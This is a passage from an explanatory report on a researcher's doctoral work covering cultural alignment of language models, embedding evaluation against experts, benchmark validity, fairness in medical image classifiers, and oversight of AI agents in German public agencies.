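This fits the threshold that Rystrøm and colleagues proposed, since the later stages of training could make a model more capable while teaching it little about culture. But Sahu and colleagues measured what was in the data, not what models forgot, and they said they didn't know how much cultural data a model needs. Their tags were also rough. Agreement between the tagging model and human reviewers on cultural content ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.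 They also cite the 2025 study as finding "no correlation" between language ability and cultural alignment, which overstates its finding of no consistent relationship.

They then tried two remedies on a small model. Further training on only the cultural examples hardly helped and lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 5 percentage points. Keeping all the data and adding labels for culture, place and subject worked better. It raised the model's score by 8 points on a test of social norms and 6 on a test of bias, but lowered it by a point on a test of cultural knowledge.

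The best evidence on recent models comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations, and compared the estimates with survey ratings. Differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 on both measures. Prompts in the local language improved the estimates a little, but no model's estimates reflected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

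Rystrøm and colleagues compared how topics ranked within a country, where a model can do well just by knowing that most people disapprove of bribery more than divorce. Eriksson and colleagues compared countries on the same situation, which is a harder and more direct test of cultural knowledge. They also found a subtler American default in three of the four models. When the prompt named no society, these models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

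Noise also remains a problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions, varying the wording and sampling repeatedly. In 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, answers varied more within a model than between models. Models that all share the same opinions would also produce this result, so it doesn't quite show that the answers are meaningless. But a change in the prompt's tone could move a model as far on a map of world cultures as the distance between real countries, so a single set of answers is weak evidence of a model's values.

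Some newer evidence suggests that more capable models align better with cultural values. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest average alignment and GPT-3.5 was among the lowest. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 sensitive questions in Arabic and had native speakers rate models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. They then trained an automatic scorer on the ratings and used it to compare models of different sizes. Scores rose with model size, from 1.98 to 3.77 within the Qwen3.5 family and from 3.13 to 3.86 within Gemma 4, much as they had for the older Gemma models in the 2025 study.

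Models could also improve without being larger. One sentence telling Gemini 3.1 to answer in line with Arab values raised its score from 3.92 to 4.57, while asking the questions in English lowered it to 3.26. An Arabic-focused model's score fell from 3.35 to 2.69 when the researchers replaced its usual instruction training with a dataset that was translated into Arabic but had no Arab cultural content. This strongly supports the 2025 paper's conclusion that cultural alignment takes dedicated work, since the model kept its ability in Arabic but lost much of its cultural alignment.

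Altinisik and colleagues also found that raters disagreed about what makes a good answer, a problem that better training can't remove. Each of the 50 answers that most divided the raters got both a 1 and a 5, usually because one rater wanted an explicitly Arab-Islamic position and another wanted an even-handed account. A value polarity score can show how many people are on each side of an issue, but not which of those kinds of answer a chatbot should give.

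## Current doctoral research on evaluating and overseeing AI in use

Rystrøm's doctorate is about what happens when people use AI systems, whereas the 2025 values study compared models with survey data and involved no users. The Oxford Internet Institute describes his focus as "socio-technical evaluations of multimodal human-AI interactions", with methods from cognitive science, machine learning and human-computer interaction. Reuben College lists explainable AI, which tries to make models' decisions understandable, instead of human-computer interaction.

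A socio-technical evaluation tests an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Many evaluations neglect the human side, according to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), although a system's success depends on how social and technical factors interact. A multimodal system handles more than one kind of material, such as text, images and speech. Rystrøm's main papers up to May 2026 study text or images separately.

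His first plan, which he presented as a poster in autumn 2024, was more specific and focused on AI agents in the Danish public sector. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often using other software. *DPhil Poster Presentation (Michaelmas 2024)* lists three planned papers, on political bias, fairness in agents' use of tools, and a framework for fair agents. His published work has loosely followed this plan.

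### Comparing text embeddings with experts

A text embedding turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers use embeddings to sort large collections of documents or survey answers into groups. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings reflect the similarities that subject experts see.

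In one statement in their data, a Danish local politician complained that complicated central regulation left municipalities too little freedom. Experts placed it closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality, because the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The best embedding model placed it closer to the statement about inequality. A general benchmark would miss this error because it scores models on standard tasks, not on the distinctions that matter to a particular group of users.

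In each round of the exercise, two experts independently arranged the same 20 statements on a blank canvas, placing similar statements close together. Six Danish experts did 14 rounds each in a half-day workshop, using statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare. Six doctoral students did seven rounds each online, using descriptions of AI projects in US federal agencies.

The researchers then took the statements three at a time and recorded which of two was closer to the third. They scored agreement as α = 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share of these comparisons on which two raters agree, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They averaged the score over a range of cutoffs that excluded near ties.

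The best of 32 models agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other, by 26.9 points on responsible AI, 18.2 on welfare and 16.1 on the American projects. The formula for these scores doubles any difference in plain agreement. On responsible AI, for example, the experts agreed with each other on roughly 82% of comparisons and with the best model on roughly 69%.

Some of the gap might arise because experts judged each statement in light of the other 19, while an embedding gives it one fixed position. To check this, the researchers built a single fixed map from the experts' own arrangements, and it still beat the best models by 13.5 to 29.9 points. But they scored the map against the same judgments they built it from, so its score is more of an upper limit than a fair comparison.

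Rystrøm and colleagues recommend that people choosing an embedding model test it with local experts as well as consulting leaderboards. The rankings support this, since the best model in the exercise was only 14th on the Danish part of a standard leaderboard. Scores in the exercise also predicted how well models grouped the Danish statements better than leaderboard scores did (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.56). The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because the exercise and the groupings came from the same canvases.

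The choice of experts matters too. Five of the six Danes worked at a think tank, and colleagues may share a way of reading that other Danes don't. The authors wanted to capture a particular group's outlook, but a different panel might prefer a different model. The rankings barely changed when they left out some of the six, which suggests the panel was large enough but doesn't show whether other Danes would rank the models the same way.

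The study also partly covers the topic of the planned paper on political bias. The best model's agreement with the experts differed by at most 0.068 on the same α scale between statements from different parties. The authors treat this difference as a possible warning sign, not as evidence of harm.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark has "construct validity" if its score is good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks for construct validity. The paper has 42 authors, including Kirk and Hale. Rystrøm is listed 26th, in a part of the list that is nearly alphabetical.

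The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445. The review led to eight recommendations:

- Define the ability being tested. About 78% of the papers did, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Measure only that ability. About 21% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which some models find difficult in itself.
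- Choose representative questions. About 12% of benchmarks used only data that was readily available, and another 27% did so in part.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training.
- Use statistics to compare models. Only 16% of papers gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the benchmark's validity. About 53% of papers offered some evidence for it.

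One example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Solving them takes reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of the three. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. The reviewers judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but wanted its makers to be clearer about what it shows about logical reasoning.

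The call for statistics follows from the evidence, since a small difference in scores means little without an estimate of the noise. The reversed results in Rystrøm's own values study suggest that the advice to check automated scoring is also sound.

The checklist as a whole has less direct support. The review counts how often benchmark designers follow good practice, but it doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow it predict real performance better. Its percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52 out of 1. It also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, weak benchmarks can do harm outside research, because policymakers and regulators increasingly refer to them, as Bean and colleagues point out.

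### Benchmarks for agents in government

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked if existing benchmarks could help a public body decide whether to use an AI agent. They drew their criteria from seven theories about public administration, automation and technology adoption. Under these criteria, a benchmark should test a whole process made of connected tasks, use realistic tasks, cover work specific to the public sector, and report cost and fairness.

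The first criterion is a response to past failures. The automated systems behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS unemployment program wrongly flagged people for fraud. Reviews of such cases often find that officials focused too much on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it.

The researchers used a language model to classify more than 1,300 papers and labelled 54 by hand to check its classifications. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance and logistics. About 21% of papers reported cost and 2% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

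That last figure makes the main finding fairly secure, since a complete benchmark would have to report both. The authors also argued, less convincingly, that the model was unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark because it applied labels more readily than they did. It did so for whole processes, which it found in 27% of papers, compared with 9% for the human labellers. But the humans identified public-sector work more often, in 24% of papers compared with the model's 15%. The count of eight could therefore be too high or too low.

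Rystrøm and colleagues advise officials to treat each missing criterion as a limit on what they can conclude from a benchmark score. This follows from the findings, since an agent with a high success rate may still be too expensive or fail one group of citizens far more than another, and a benchmark that measures neither cannot rule out these problems. Their call for researchers to build better benchmarks depends more on the criteria themselves. They did not test whether a benchmark that meets the criteria would predict how an agent performs in a real agency, and they set aside whether building one is feasible.

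### Fairness with little data

The public-sector paper notes that fairness can mean equal performance for every group or a minimum standard that every group must reach, and gives medical diagnosis as an example where the minimum is appropriate. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) developed a way to enforce such a minimum on models that classify medical images. They focused on recall, the share of people with a disease whom the model correctly identifies.

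Minority groups often have few images in a dataset. Developers need to hold some back to check for fairness, but that leaves fewer for training. Rystrøm and his co-authors trained several classifiers, each with a different part of the data held back. They used the held-back part to adjust each classifier until its recall reached the minimum in every group, and then combined the classifiers' predictions by vote.

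Voting only helps if the classifiers are good enough to start with. If three classifiers each detect 70% of cases and make errors independently, the majority detects 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If each detects 40%, the majority detects only 35.2%. Recall therefore has to be above 50%, with a margin for small samples. The authors set the required recall on the held-back data at

0.5 + ½*z*√(1/*m* + 1/*n*),

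where *m* and *n* are the numbers of positive cases in the held-back data and the final test data, and *z* depends on the confidence wanted. With 50 cases in each and 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 and the required recall is about 66%.

The 50% figure assumes that the classifiers make independent errors, which is doubtful because they share the same underlying network. The authors acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on this assumption, but argue that some threshold exists without it. On two datasets, they found that no group met the condition for voting to help when recall was below 50%. Across three datasets, their method gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than existing ones. Setting a minimum recall doesn't limit false alarms, so a hospital would have to check those separately. The study tested models on existing datasets, without doctors or patients, so it is further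 from Rystrøm's stated topic than his other doctoral work.

### Oversight after approval

Testing an agent before deployment can't show everything it will do afterwards. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, by Chris Schmitz, Rystrøm and Jan Batzner, examines whether public bodies are ready to supervise agents. Their literature review identified five needs: coordination between departments, visibility into what agents do, testing before use, security, and independent auditing. Schmitz then interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

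The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which can often veto a project. Project teams consult these units at particular moments, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data or add a feature. Officials don't generally treat oversight as a continuing job once a unit has approved a system. Some described their relationship with these units as adversarial and said they reduced a project's scope before the units got involved.

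This arrangement suits software that does the same thing every day. But an agent that answers citizens' questions about building regulations, an example from the interview guide, has to search databases, interpret the rules and draft a reply each time, and the unit that approved it at launch sees none of those choices. Communication already takes too much effort, and it would take far more if every important action required another consultation.

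Schmitz and his co-authors recommend that the departments using the agents do much of the daily oversight, with coordination and some oversight handled centrally. They also want designers to build oversight tools with non-technical staff and to let people take over when older systems make automated monitoring unreliable.

The interviews are decent evidence about how German agencies approve digital projects, but much weaker evidence about AI agents. Following the interview guide, Schmitz explained what an agent was and asked officials what they thought would need to change, so their answers about agents were largely predictions. He recruited all six officials through an AI course he organised, and most people on the course didn't volunteer, often for security or privacy reasons. The authors caution against applying the results directly to other countries.

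The case for continuous oversight is still convincing, because it follows mainly from how agents work. It is less clear that the departments using agents should provide it. The officials said that staff outside digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw extra oversight as a burden. The authors recommend training and recognise that working with agents could affect their supervisors' judgment. But they have no evidence that a busy caseworker would catch an agent's mistakes.

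The interviews give more support to teams that combine project staff with compliance experts, since officials who had worked in such teams reported more successful projects. However, the officials were judging their own teams and talking about projects in general. An agency could learn more by running the same agent under both arrangements and counting the errors caught under each.
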